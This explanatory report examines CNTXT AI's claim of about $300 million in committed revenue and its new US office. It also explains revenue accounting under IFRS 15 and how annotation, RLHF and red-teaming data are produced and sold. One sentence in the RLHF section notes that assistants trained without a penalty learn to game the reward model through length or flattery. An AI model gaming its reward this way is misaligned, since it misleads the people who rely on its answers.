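# CNTXT AI's AED 1 billion in committed revenue and its first US office

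## What CNTXT AI announced, and what the company is

On 20 October 2026, CNTXT AI, an artificial intelligence company based in Abu Dhabi, announced that it had passed AED 1.1 billion in committed revenue and opened its first office in the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) pegs the dirham (AED) at about 3.67 to the US dollar, so this is roughly $300 million. Most of it comes from US hyperscalers, AI developers and large enterprises, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Mohammad Abu Sheikh’s CNTXT AI Reaches US$300 Million in Committed Revenue*. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

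Committed revenue is money that the company says customers have agreed to pay, whether or not it has done the work yet. In the copy of the company's Arabic release published by the Jordanian news site Khaberni, *رائد الأعمال الأردني محمد أبو شيخ يقود CNTXT AI لتجاوز 300 مليون* (2026), the headline refers to "contractual revenue", but the first paragraph gives an annual revenue rate of more than $300 million. An annual rate would describe what the company already earns, which is a much stronger claim. The English-language coverage, including two interviews with the chief executive, Mohammad Abu Sheikh, uses the term "committed revenue" throughout, and that is the safer reading.

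The new office is in Milpitas, at the southern end of San Francisco Bay. It doubles as a deployment centre, where the company tests clients' robots and partners' hardware before they go to a workplace. The Wall Street Journal first reported the expansion, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. Abu Sheikh told the newsletter that the company has to work in the same time zone as the customers who account for most of its committed revenue. In the first year of US operations, he plans to hire vice presidents for revenue and for marketing, along with 15 to 25 commercial staff.

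This is a smaller US presence than some other Emirati companies have. Core42, the cloud arm of the Abu Dhabi group G42, is expanding a site in Buffalo, New York, from 18 to 60 megawatts. CNTXT AI also wants its office to bring American business to the Gulf. In the release, it offered US government agencies and companies a route to "sovereign" AI in the Middle East, meaning systems that a government or company runs under its own control, with data stored where local rules require.

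### The three businesses

CNTXT AI sells training data, Arabic AI models and data for robots. EnterpriseAM ranks training data as the largest business and robot data as the fastest growing, but neither the newsletter nor the company has given a revenue figure or growth rate for any of the three.

Most of the training data business is annotation, which means adding labels, transcripts, ratings or corrections to data so that a model can learn from it. An annotator might outline every pedestrian in a street photograph, or correct a machine's transcript of a phone call. In its October release, the company listed several related services: finding data for clients, having specialists rate a model's answers so that the developer can train it towards the better ones, measuring how well finished models perform, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. Software labels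 the data first, and specialists decide the cases that need judgement. The company says its strength is hard-to-get data, such as scientific and industrial material and anything in Arabic.

Abu Sheikh told EnterpriseAM that about 90% of the clients in this part of the company, as opposed to 90% of its revenue, are in Silicon Valley, and that most of those are hyperscalers and robotics labs. The presence of robotics labs suggests that the company's largest business and its fastest-growing one are not sharply separated, since a lab that buys recordings of warehouse work could count as a client of either.

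The main product of the models business is Munsit, a family of models that turn spoken Arabic into text and text into speech. The company says it trained them on more than 110,000 hours of Arabic audio in more than 25 dialects, and that Munsit has more than 300,000 users, about twice the number it gave in June. It also calls Munsit the most accurate Arabic voice AI, citing first place on a public leaderboard.

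The third business serves physical AI, the industry's name for AI that controls robots and other machines. CNTXT AI records people doing real tasks and sells the recordings to robotics labs, which use them to teach machines. Abu Sheikh argues that AI models have outgrown the available training data, and that the shortage is worst for robots meant to work in kitchens and warehouses. He says buyers now have enough computing power and hardware but lack real-world data they can legally use. He argues that the Gulf can supply this data because it has a large blue-collar workforce and its hotels, warehouses and data centres resemble those in the US and Europe.

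Al Bayan's *«سنتكست إيه آي» تستثمر 183 مليون درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي المادي* put the network at 500 partner businesses and more than 100,000 contributors, who do the recording, in more than 20 countries. It also reports the company's plan to invest $50 million in physical AI across the US and the Middle East. Abu Sheikh concedes that the market for the data is young. He told EnterpriseAM that a great deal of data is being collected, but very few humanoid robots are at work anywhere yet.

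### Who the customers are

The company did not name the hyperscalers behind its headline figure. The US companies it named in October, Boston AI, SPSoft and Clarity, use Munsit. They build products in English and need Arabic for customer service, voice agents and transcription. They are evidence of some American demand for the company's second-largest business, but not of demand for its largest.

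Two hyperscalers, Oracle and Amazon, appear in CNTXT AI's earlier publicity as suppliers. When the company raised money in June 2026, it said that it "works with" Oracle, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which could be read to mean that they are customers. Zawya's *CNTXT leverages AWS cloud to empower UAE start-up and Abu Dhabi government* (2024) describes Amazon lending technical staff to help CNTXT build a licensing and inspection platform for the Abu Dhabi government on Amazon's cloud. Zawya's *CNTXT and Oracle strengthen AI collaboration to drive innovation* describes Oracle providing the computing infrastructure for Nbula, CNTXT's platform for building and training models on a client's own data. Either company may also buy training data from CNTXT AI, and confidentiality terms could explain why nobody says so, but these partnerships do not show that either does.

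Most of the named customers are in the Gulf. CNTXT AI's *Mohammad Abu Sheikh, Founder & CEO of CNTXT* (2025) includes praise, under the heading "What Our Clients Say", from the finance chief of ADNOC Drilling, the heads of Nationwide Middle East Properties and VentureOne, and a co-founder of Actualize. CNTXT AI has since bought Actualize, and VentureOne is the parent of one of CNTXT AI's main investors.

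### How the company grew

Mohammad Abu Sheikh is a Jordanian entrepreneur who was 25 at the time of the announcement. The October release lists him as the founder, though the company's site also lists Hasan Abu Sheikh as a co-founder. Mohammad also runs SMPL AI, a $25 million fund for young AI companies. He previously built LocAI and sold it to AI71.

AI71 appears repeatedly in CNTXT AI's history. Cabral (2023) reported in *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* that Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council created AI71 to build on the Falcon language models, which the council's Technology Innovation Institute develops. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi sees returns from major tech investments* (2026) describes the council as government-backed.

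CNTXT AI began as a data supplier. The timeline on its *About us* page starts in October 2022 with infrastructure for labelling data, followed in January 2023 by a "data studio" making content for private institutes. According to the timeline, CNTXT then worked on an Arabic chatbot with a partner called Astra, formed a joint venture with the Arabic annotation firm Tarjama, and helped G42 with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses. The timeline lists an "exclusive deal" with AI71 in April 2024. Zawya's *CNTXT partners with AI71 at GITEX Global 2024* (2024) describes a further agreement that October, under which CNTXT became AI71's preferred annotation partner and gave AI71 and its customers access to CNTXT's software.

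Robots do not appear in any of this early material. In 2024 the company still presented itself as a data services business that helped organisations get ready for AI. So the robot data business is probably quite new, and fast growth is easier from a small base.

In June 2026 CNTXT AI raised $60 million in a Series A, usually a young company's first large round of investment. AI71 co-led the round with BlueFive Capital, an asset manager that Hazem Ben-Gacem founded in late 2024 and incorporated in Abu Dhabi. CNTXT AI said it would use the money to develop products, enter new markets and install AI systems for businesses and governments. It did not announce a valuation.

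By then AI71 had bought the founder's previous company and had been a client of the current one for at least 20 months. Reda Nidhakou, who heads AI71's parent VentureOne and sits on AI71's board, welcomed both the 2024 partnership and the 2026 investment. The VentureOne client testimonial on CNTXT AI's website is also his. In October 2026 CNTXT AI credited three regional institutions by name with supporting its growth: the Technology Innovation Institute, VentureOne and Nationwide Middle East Properties. The first two belong to the same government-backed council.

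AI71's investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence than one from a firm with no earlier ties would be. There is nothing improper in it, and an investor that has used a supplier's work knows more about it than a stranger would. The investment also has little bearing on the $300 million, most of which is supposed to come from American customers.

Also in June, CNTXT AI bought Actualize, which Muhammed Shabreen and Khalid Ghiboub founded in 2023. Actualize makes Arabic voice agents, programs that talk with callers in their own dialect and carry out requests such as making a booking or updating a record. Munsit could already transcribe and speak, and the purchase added the software to act on requests. Shabreen became CNTXT AI's chief technology officer and Ghiboub took charge of its AI models, according to Zawya's *CNTXT AI acquires Actualize to strengthen Arabic Voice AI*. The company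 did not disclose the price.

### Where the accounts differ

Sources disagree about when CNTXT AI was founded. The company's October release says 2024, and EnterpriseAM accordingly calls it two years old. Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 2023, and the company's own timeline begins in 2022. The 2024 date may mark a legal incorporation or a fresh start after the sale of LocAI, which could hardly have happened before AI71 was founded in November 2023. The founding year affects how quickly the company appears to have grown, since $300 million in commitments is more striking after two years than after four.

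Reports conflict on whether the US office has opened and where it is. The company announced on 20 October that the office had opened, and EnterpriseAM says it is already being used for testing. Ten days after the announcement, The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported from its own interview with Abu Sheikh that the company "will soon open its first office in San Francisco". The Arabic release carries a dateline of Sunnyvale, which is close to Milpitas and some 40 miles south of San Francisco. The National may have used the city's name loosely for the whole Bay Area and misjudged the timing, or the company may have taken the premises in October and still been preparing to open them. EnterpriseAM's account is more likely to be right because it is more detailed, giving both a town and a function. But every version comes from the company or its chief executive, so an address or a visit would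 be better evidence than another article.

According to the June funding release, which Zawya's *CNTXT AI closes $60mln Series A to deploy sovereign AI globally* reproduces, Munsit alone "serves more than 250 enterprises and 150,000 users". In October CNTXT AI claimed more than 250 government and enterprise customers across all three businesses. Both statements can be true, because "more than 250" is only a minimum. If they are, almost every customer in the October count could be a Munsit customer, and the data business would depend on a few very large buyers. That would fit the company's statement that US hyperscalers, AI developers and large enterprises account for most of its committed revenue. It would also leave the company badly exposed if one of those buyers cancelled. Alternatively, someone may have reused a round number without checking what it originally counted. Munsit's reported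 users doubled between the two announcements while the customer figure stayed the same, which also suggests that the number was reused.

It is also unclear whether the robot-training facilities CNTXT AI claimed in October were open yet. The company said that month that it owned them, and EnterpriseAM and Entrepreneur Middle East repeated this in the present tense. Yet at the end of October, Abu Sheikh told The National that the company would create several such facilities in the UAE, with at least one operating in November and others soon after. The company planned 30,000 square feet across Dubai and Abu Dhabi, a site in Amman due by the end of November, and another in India. Either it already had older sites that it did not describe, or it was counting buildings that had yet to open.

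## How to read a figure for committed revenue

No accounting standard defines committed revenue. A company that uses the term decides which agreements to count and how many years of payments to include, so two companies with identical contracts could announce very different totals. Several related measures have clearer meanings, and readers need to know how they differ before they can interpret CNTXT AI's figure of AED 1.1 billion.

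### Four measures of one contract

Signed bookings are the total value of the contracts customers sign in a given period, counted in full on the day of signing. Recognised revenue is the part a company may record in its accounts because it has delivered the goods or service. The remaining performance obligation, often called the backlog, is the accounting figure for contracted work the company has not yet delivered. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year. Software companies often quote a version called annual recurring revenue, which covers subscriptions and other repeating payments.

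An example in Deloitte's *What Private Companies Should Know About the New Revenue Recognition Standard* shows how far these figures can diverge for a single sale, even when all of them are correct. A publisher sells a two-year magazine subscription for $24 on 1 April, and the reader pays the full amount at once. By 31 December the publisher has delivered nine monthly issues, so it has recognised $9 of revenue and has a remaining performance obligation of $15. Its bookings from the sale were $24, and its annualised revenue, at $1 a month, is $12.

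Committed revenue is closest to signed bookings. But a company may also keep a running total of everything customers have ever agreed to pay, including for work it has already finished. If CNTXT AI counts this way, some of its $300 million would be money it has already earned and spent, and the total would fall only if a customer cancelled.

### When a sale becomes revenue

The main international rules are in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014), or IFRS 15. American companies follow a nearly identical standard called ASC 606. Crowley and Bauer's *Boards issue guidance on revenue from contracts with customers* (2014) explains that the US and international standard-setters issued the two together as a single model. CNTXT AI has not said which it uses, but the choice makes little difference to the timing of revenue.

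Under the IFRS Foundation's standard, a company works through five steps. It identifies the contract, identifies each separate promise in it, works out the price, divides the price among the promises, and recognises revenue as it keeps each one. A company keeps a promise when the customer gains control of the good or service, meaning the customer can decide how to use it and gets nearly all the benefit. Signing a contract or receiving payment is not enough to recognise revenue. If a client pays in advance, the company must record a liability until it delivers.

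CNTXT AI would probably recognise revenue at different times for different products. Revenue from a Munsit subscription would build up month by month, because the client uses the service as the company supplies it. Revenue from annotating a client's own data would also tend to count as the work proceeds, because the company is improving something the client already controls. CNTXT AI could sell the same library of warehouse recordings to several robotics labs, so it would normally recognise revenue from each sale only when the lab receives the recordings and can use them.

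The customer's acceptance of the work is one sign that control has passed. If a lab can inspect a batch of recordings and reject it for poor quality, the company may have to wait for the lab's approval before it can count the sale, even though it has already paid the people who made the recordings.

### What companies have to disclose

IFRS 15 also requires a company to disclose its total remaining performance obligation and explain when it expects to turn that amount into revenue. The company may leave out contracts that it originally expected to last a year or less, and some contracts under which it bills a fixed amount for each hour of work. A data supplier with many short or hourly jobs could therefore report a small obligation despite having plenty of work ahead. A low figure would not, by itself, disprove a larger claim about commitments.

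The American standard has the same requirement for public companies, but private ones can opt out of it. According to Deloitte, private companies can also leave out most of the breakdown of revenue by product, region or type of customer. The international standard has no such opt-out for private companies. But its disclosures appear in financial statements, and CNTXT AI has not released any statements with its announcements.

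The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the American public, set out separate expectations in the Federal Register (2020) for figures that companies devise themselves, such as sales per square foot or revenue per user. It generally expects a company to define the figure clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it. The company should also consider whether it needs to disclose the estimates behind the figure. If it changes the method, it should consider explaining what changed, why, and by how much the result moved.

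That guidance covers reports that companies, including foreign ones, file with the SEC. CNTXT AI is private and doesn't have to give the public such an explanation. Its investors may well have seen the contracts, since they can ask for information as a condition of investing. Anyone else has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

### Five checks on a commitment

The first question is whether the contract binds the customer. Companies sometimes count letters of intent as committed revenue, or framework agreements that set prices but don't oblige the client to buy anything until it sends a work order. Under the IFRS Foundation's standard, an agreement counts as a contract only if it creates rights and duties that a court could enforce. Both sides must have approved it and committed to it, and its terms must make clear what each will receive and how the customer will pay. The company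 must also think it probable that it will collect the money, which is a safer assumption with Amazon or Google than with a young robotics lab that depends on its next funding round.

A 
total also means little unless the reader knows how many years it covers. Work worth $300 million would make CNTXT AI a large data supplier if it were all done in one year, but over five years it comes to $60 million a year. Renewals can also inflate the total if the company assumes that a customer will extend a one-year contract and counts the later years in advance.

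The third check is whether the customer has promised to buy a minimum amount. Many service contracts set only a maximum, and a customer may be free to buy far less. IFRS 15 treats an option to buy more at the normal price as a marketing offer, which the company accounts for only when the customer takes it up. So if a hyperscaler agrees to buy at least $10 million of annotation and may buy up to $50 million at the normal price, the optional $40 million is not part of the remaining performance obligation, though a company could still include it in committed revenue.

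A customer's right to cancel can reduce even a guaranteed minimum. The standard covers only the period in which both sides have enforceable rights and duties. If either side can end a three-year contract at one month's notice without penalty, the firm commitment is closer to one month than to three years. If each side can cancel a contract before any work or payment has taken place, without owing the other anything, there is no contract for accounting purposes. A right to payment for work already done protects the company only partly, because it does not cover the revenue expected from the remaining years.

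Finally, a reader needs to know how much of the money the company passes on. A data supplier pays contributors, the people who record or label the data, and it may also pay the businesses where they work. Accountants treat a supplier as a principal if it controls the service before the client receives it, and a principal reports the whole bill as revenue. A supplier that only arranges for someone else to do the work is an agent and reports just its fee.

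CNTXT AI would probably count as a principal for most of its data work. It says it checks the recordings, labels them and turns them into structured data for clients, and a company that combines other people's work into a finished product normally controls that product. It could then properly report the full amount it bills as revenue, even if most of the money went straight to contributors, so readers can't infer from its status as a principal how much the company keeps.

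### An invented example

The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of CNTXT AI's contracts. Suppose a data supplier announces $300 million in committed revenue from three-year contracts. The customers have guaranteed only 30% of that amount, in equal yearly minimums, and the supplier pays contributors 60% of whatever it bills.

| | If customers buy the full amount | If they buy only the guaranteed minimum |
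|---|---|---|
| Total over three years | $300 million | $90 million |
| Billings per year | $100 million | $30 million |
| Paid to contributors per year | $60 million | $18 million |
| Left per year before other costs | $40 million | $12 million |

The supplier still has to pay for its engineers, reviewers, sales staff, computing and rent out of the amount in the last line, so it could be losing money in either column.

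On the day the customers sign, the supplier has recognised no revenue, and its remaining performance obligation is $90 million. If the customers buy only the minimum in the first year, the supplier recognises $30 million and has an obligation of $60 million left. If they buy the full $100 million, it recognises all of that, but the obligation left is still $60 million, because that is all they have guaranteed for the last two years. The announced figure is $300 million in both cases.

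A cancellation clause would change the result again. If either side could leave without penalty at three months' notice, the firm part at any moment would be a quarter of the annual minimum, or $7.5 million. The customers might still stay for the full three years, and most might buy more than they had promised, but the supplier could only forecast that, and could be wrong.

### How far such figures have diverged elsewhere

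Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS), a Saudi company that builds data centres, has published contract values far above its yearly sales. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that MIS's contract for an AI data centre with Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, had grown from 50 to 250 megawatts and was worth more than 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion). That was about seven times the revenue MIS reported for 2025. MIS has to build the data centre to earn the money, so the contract's value is a poor measure of its past sales.

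MIS, which is listed on the Saudi stock exchange, announced a contract with Humain early in 2026. It told the exchange that the contract would last 12 months and forecast its value at more than 155% of the company's 2024 revenue. Zawya calculated this as about $501 million. From the contract's length and the comparison with past revenue, investors could tell that MIS would have to more than double its usual output for a year, and could ask whether it had the staff and equipment to do so.

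Annualised figures can mislead in a different way. They multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve, so they exceed the past year's sales when a company is growing, especially if it is growing fast. Fortune (2025) cited a report that OpenAI had nearly doubled its revenue in seven months and reached an annualised rate of $12 billion, or about $1 billion a month. If monthly revenue had climbed steadily from a little over $500 million, and had been no higher before then, OpenAI's sales over the previous 12 months would have been roughly $8 billion at most. Although this is an estimate from the growth rate and not a figure from OpenAI's accounts, the actual gap must have been large.

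In May, the AI software company Glean (2026) announced the same headline number as CNTXT AI, $300 million, but called it annual recurring revenue. Glean said it reached that level 15 months after reaching $100 million. Its figure is a yearly rate, while CNTXT AI's could cover several years. If CNTXT AI's contracts ran for three years, as in the invented example, its $300 million would average $100 million a year, a third of Glean's figure.

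SpaceX gave more detail about a commitment in a regulatory filing shortly before its stock market debut. Trends MENA reported that Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for computing power, including access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $30 billion over 33 months, or $11 billion in a full year. The customer, price and dates are all public, so readers can calculate these totals themselves.

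Young companies nevertheless have good reasons to publish figures for future work. Banks, suppliers and job applicants want to know whether work is coming, and recognised revenue records only the past, which is a poor guide in a fast-growing business. A start-up that signs its first large contract in October will show little of it in that year's accounts, although it may have to hire hundreds of people immediately. Anyone who looked only at MIS's 2025 revenue would have missed a contract worth seven times as much.

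Regulators accept much of this argument. In guidance published in the Federal Register, the SEC repeated its earlier view that every business has a few critical variables that show its "pulse", and encouraged companies to let investors see the business as management does. The law firm Davis Polk, in *SEC Issues Disclosure Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Other Metrics*, read the guidance as favouring such figures, provided companies define them accurately. The requirement to disclose the remaining performance obligation has a similar purpose. These points support publishing a commitments figure with its terms, but lend little support to publishing the total alone.

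### What CNTXT AI has disclosed

CNTXT AI has not published the information needed for any of the five checks. Neither the October release nor Mohammad Abu Sheikh's interview with EnterpriseAM includes a definition of committed revenue, the length of the contracts, the guaranteed share, the cancellation terms or the share that goes to contributors. The company has not given recognised revenue for any period or named any of the large American customers behind the total.

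The word "committed" suggests that the customers have some obligation, not just an interest in buying, but that obligation could be of almost any strength. If all the contracts are firm and last one year, the company has $300 million of work for that year. On the terms in the invented example, it can count on $30 million a year. The announcement fits both cases, though the first business is ten times the size of the second.

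The Arabic release that Khaberni published describes the $300 million as an annual revenue rate instead, which fits poorly with the company's other publicity. In its June funding release, which Zawya carried, CNTXT AI gave numbers for users, enterprises and minutes of speech, but no revenue figure. If its revenue had been approaching $300 million a year, the company would have had an obvious reason to mention it when announcing a $60 million investment. The Arabic wording is more likely a loose translation of "committed revenue".

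Nearly all of the committed revenue presumably comes from training data and robot data rather than from Munsit. In the same June release, the company said that Munsit had processed more than one million minutes of speech, which would have brought in only about $100,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents a minute. Munsit may earn more from licences or from building voice agents, and its use has probably grown since June, but its revenue would need to be hundreds of times that estimate to account for much of $300 million. The company also describes training data as its largest business.

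Confidentiality may explain why CNTXT AI does not name its largest customers, but it does not justify withholding the information needed for the five checks. The company could publish the average length of its contracts and the guaranteed share of the total without identifying its customers. An auditor could confirm both figures without publishing the contracts.

### The named regional customers

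In October, CNTXT AI credited three regional institutions: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Nationwide Middle East Properties and VentureOne. Entrepreneur Middle East described them as "partners and customers". TII and VentureOne belong to the same group as AI71, which co-led CNTXT AI's June funding round.

Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) heads the group. While seeking research partners, ATRC (2025) listed three subsidiaries: ASPIRE, which looks for uses for new technology; TII, which does applied research; and VentureOne, which handles commercialisation.

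VentureOne, whose chief executive sits on AI71's board, established AI71, according to Inc. Arabia's *The GCC's Tech Vanguard*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's government page, *AI71*, lists the company as part of the council. Neither source gives VentureOne's ownership percentage.

So the council's group includes an investor in CNTXT AI that is also a client, as well as two other named partners or customers of CNTXT AI. No comparable tie is known for Nationwide Middle East Properties.

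When one member of a group invests in a supplier and other members buy its services, demand can look stronger than it is, because the supplier can announce both an investment and a list of customers although one owner is behind all of it. There is no evidence that anyone planned this at CNTXT AI, and the purchases have an ordinary explanation. In the release that Khaberni published, the company said its work with regional institutions included specialised language data, methods for annotating several languages and ways of testing Arabic models. TII develops language models, so it would need all of these regardless of who owned shares in the supplier.

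It is also uncertain how much any of the three pays. In the release, the company mentioned "deployments and partnerships" without saying which of the institutions were paying customers. Under the IFRS Foundation's standard, a partner that shares the risks and benefits of a joint project may not count as a customer. The standard also requires a supplier to treat contracts with related organisations as a single contract if it signs them at about the same time and negotiates them as one package. The company might therefore have to account for its deals with TII and VentureOne as one contract, even if it lists them as separate customers.

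Most of the AED 1.1 billion is supposed to come from the United States, so all other customers together would account for less than half, or under about $150 million. The council's share could be a small part of that. Discounting the regional customers entirely would still leave the larger, American part to explain.

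## How training data is made and sold to AI developers

Most of CNTXT AI's committed revenue presumably comes from orders for training data. Suppose an American AI developer wants its assistant to recognise complaints in bank customers' Gulf Arabic messages, and orders 50,000 labelled messages. The steps in filling this hypothetical order are typical.

### One order from start to delivery

The buyer starts with a specification that sets the number of messages, the dialects, the labels, the deadline and the acceptable error rate. It should also state who owns the finished data, because a supplier that keeps the rights can sell the same messages to other developers.

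The supplier then has to get the messages. It can license real ones from a bank, after someone has removed names and account numbers, or pay people to invent them. Real messages are usually more useful because people paid to write complaints tend to write more neatly than angry customers.

It also needs annotators who read the dialect. Large American suppliers recruit specialists through video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses applicants' speech as well as their answers, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Mercor, one of these suppliers, says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants.

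Before annotators start, the supplier writes rules for the labels and tests them on a small batch. For example, "Why has my transfer failed again?" is a complaint phrased as a question, and without a rule two sensible people will label it differently.

A model then labels every message, and people correct the results. They can skim the high-confidence labels and spend their time on the doubtful ones, which is roughly how CNTXT AI describes its own process. A tired annotator may accept whatever label is already on the screen, and time limits make that more likely. One contractor told Bianet that an AI lab had sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that contractors lost their pay for any task that ran over.

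A reviewer who knows both the dialect and banking settles the disputed messages and checks a sample of the rest. If the same dispute keeps coming up, the supplier rewrites the rule and corrects the earlier labels.

Finally, the buyer inspects the delivery. If the specification allows 3% errors and the buyer finds 40 wrong labels in a random 500, the error rate is 8% and the buyer can refuse the batch. The supplier may then have to pay its annotators again to fix the labels.

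Some buyers now run a harder test, training a model with and without the new data to see whether it makes any difference. Model developers have blacklisted suppliers whose data proved to be a mess, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry. Expert review does not guarantee quality. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose problems human developers had screened. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems they checked.

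### Measuring whether annotators agree

Suppliers often have two people label part of an order independently, to see whether the rules lead different readers to the same answer. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. Here two annotators have labelled the same 100 messages:

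| | Annotator B: complaint | Annotator B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: complaint | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Annotator A: other | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 messages, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator calls 15% of the messages complaints. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "complaint" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and on "other" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745.

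κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. By a common rule of thumb, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but this pair would still worry the buyer because they agreed on only 10 of the 20 messages that at least one of them marked as a complaint. If annotator B had marked everything "other" without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 85% of the messages, but kappa would have been 0.

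Annotators can agree with each other, and so get a high kappa, even when their labels are wrong. They may misread a Gulf idiom in the same way, or both accept a wrong label suggested by the machine. To guard against the second error, a careful supplier hides the machine's label on some messages. CNTXT AI's October announcement included no agreement scores or rejection rates for its annotation work.

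### How choices between two answers train a model

Much of what developers want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal, has no single right label. So annotators compare answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads a prompt and two answers from the model, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers A:

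P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B) and e ≈ 2.718

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The gap can also be calculated from people's choices. If 80 of 100 people prefer A, its score should be higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the chances.

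The developer trains the reward model by adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice carries a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the chosen answer. If that probability was 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If the person instead chose the other answer, which had a probability of 27%, the penalty is 1.31 and the scores move further.

The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. Without that penalty, assistants tend to produce answers that score well for bad reasons, such as length or flattery. The assistant also learns the annotators' preferences, so if they rate elegant Arabic above correct banking advice, it will learn to write elegantly even when the advice is wrong.

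Suppliers also sell evaluation and red teaming of finished models, which show developers what to fix next.

### What buyers still pay people for

Models can now do much of the simple labelling that suppliers used to sell in bulk. Scale AI, which began with many contractors labelling text and images, has had to recruit nurses and people with doctorates. A single expert annotation could cost up to $100, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

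Demand has since moved towards tasks that a model can practise. A supplier might build the bank a simulated back office where the model has to resolve a complaint, and a program that checks whether the refund reached the right account. The industry calls the simulation an environment and the checking program a verifier. People still have to design the tasks and decide what counts as success.

Buyers also want records of real work, which they can't collect from the web. 硅星人 reports that in China, one record of a user's actions in an application costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work costs about 10,000 yuan. Dina (2026) reports in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* that OOAK, after raising only $3.7 million, passed $100 million in annualised revenue by selling real company records to AI labs.

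CNTXT AI's emphasis on Arabic and industrial data fits this market. A model that handles Gulf dialect badly also labels it badly, so people have to do more of the work and buyers have few cheap substitutes. But this advantage shrinks as developers use the data, because each good batch helps them build models that need less of it.

### The case that the market will shrink

Some people expect developers to need far less human work. If a model can compare two answers as well as a person can, developers can use it instead at almost no cost. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so training may not need a person or a model to judge answers at all. Models can also write new examples, known as synthetic data. Some researchers think training in simulated environments could replace human feedback in certain areas (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).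 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments, in July 2026.

Suppliers are also automating their own work. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported that micro1, another competitor, is raising its margins partly by having software describe videos with no human involved. Developers that still want human labellers can hire them directly. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted labellers on their own staff to keep their data secure.

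So far, spending has grown anyway. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. But developers may be paying specialists heavily for a few years so that they can stop, which makes this growth limited evidence of lasting demand. A better reason to expect demand to last is that a model can't supply facts nobody has recorded. It can generate variations on complaints in its training data, but those won't show how customers of a particular bank in Muscat write, and the developer still needs real messages to check the synthetic ones. 硅星人 also mentions reports of experts putting their names to synthetic data, which would make little sense unless buyers valued human work more highly.

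Demand for simple labelling will probably keep falling, while demand for specialist work and records of real activity lasts longer. CNTXT AI has not said how much of its sales comes from each.

### How large the competitors are

CNTXT AI competes with Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and micro1, all of which sell to large AI developers. The most reliable 2026 figure is Mercor's, from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The research firm Sacra has published later estimates for Mercor and, in *micro1*, for micro1. Scale AI gave Forbes its 2025 revenue for *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), and Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection for 2026. The most recent figure for Surge AI is a 2024 total in TechCrunch's *Micro1, a competitor to Scale AI, raises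 funds at $500M valuation*. Turing does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

| Company | Figure | What kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | Estimated annualised gross revenue, end of October 2026 | Sacra |
| micro1 | $500 million | Annualised gross revenue, August 2026 | Inc. Russia |
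| micro1 | $1 billion | Estimated annualised revenue, October 2026 | Sacra |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | Full-year revenue, 2025 | Forbes |
| Scale AI | Over $1 billion | Projected full-year revenue, 2026 | Livemint |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Reported full-year revenue, 2024 | TechCrunch |
| CNTXT AI | $300 million | Committed revenue, October 2026 | EnterpriseAM |

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before the supplier pays its contractors. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its gross revenue, slightly more than the 60% in the invented contract above. Mercor's gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. micro1 has annualised gross revenue of $500 million and keeps between $150 million and $200 million after paying contractors. Inc. Russia says micro1 keeps 60%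 to 70% of gross revenue, but the publication's own figures imply that the company pays out that share.

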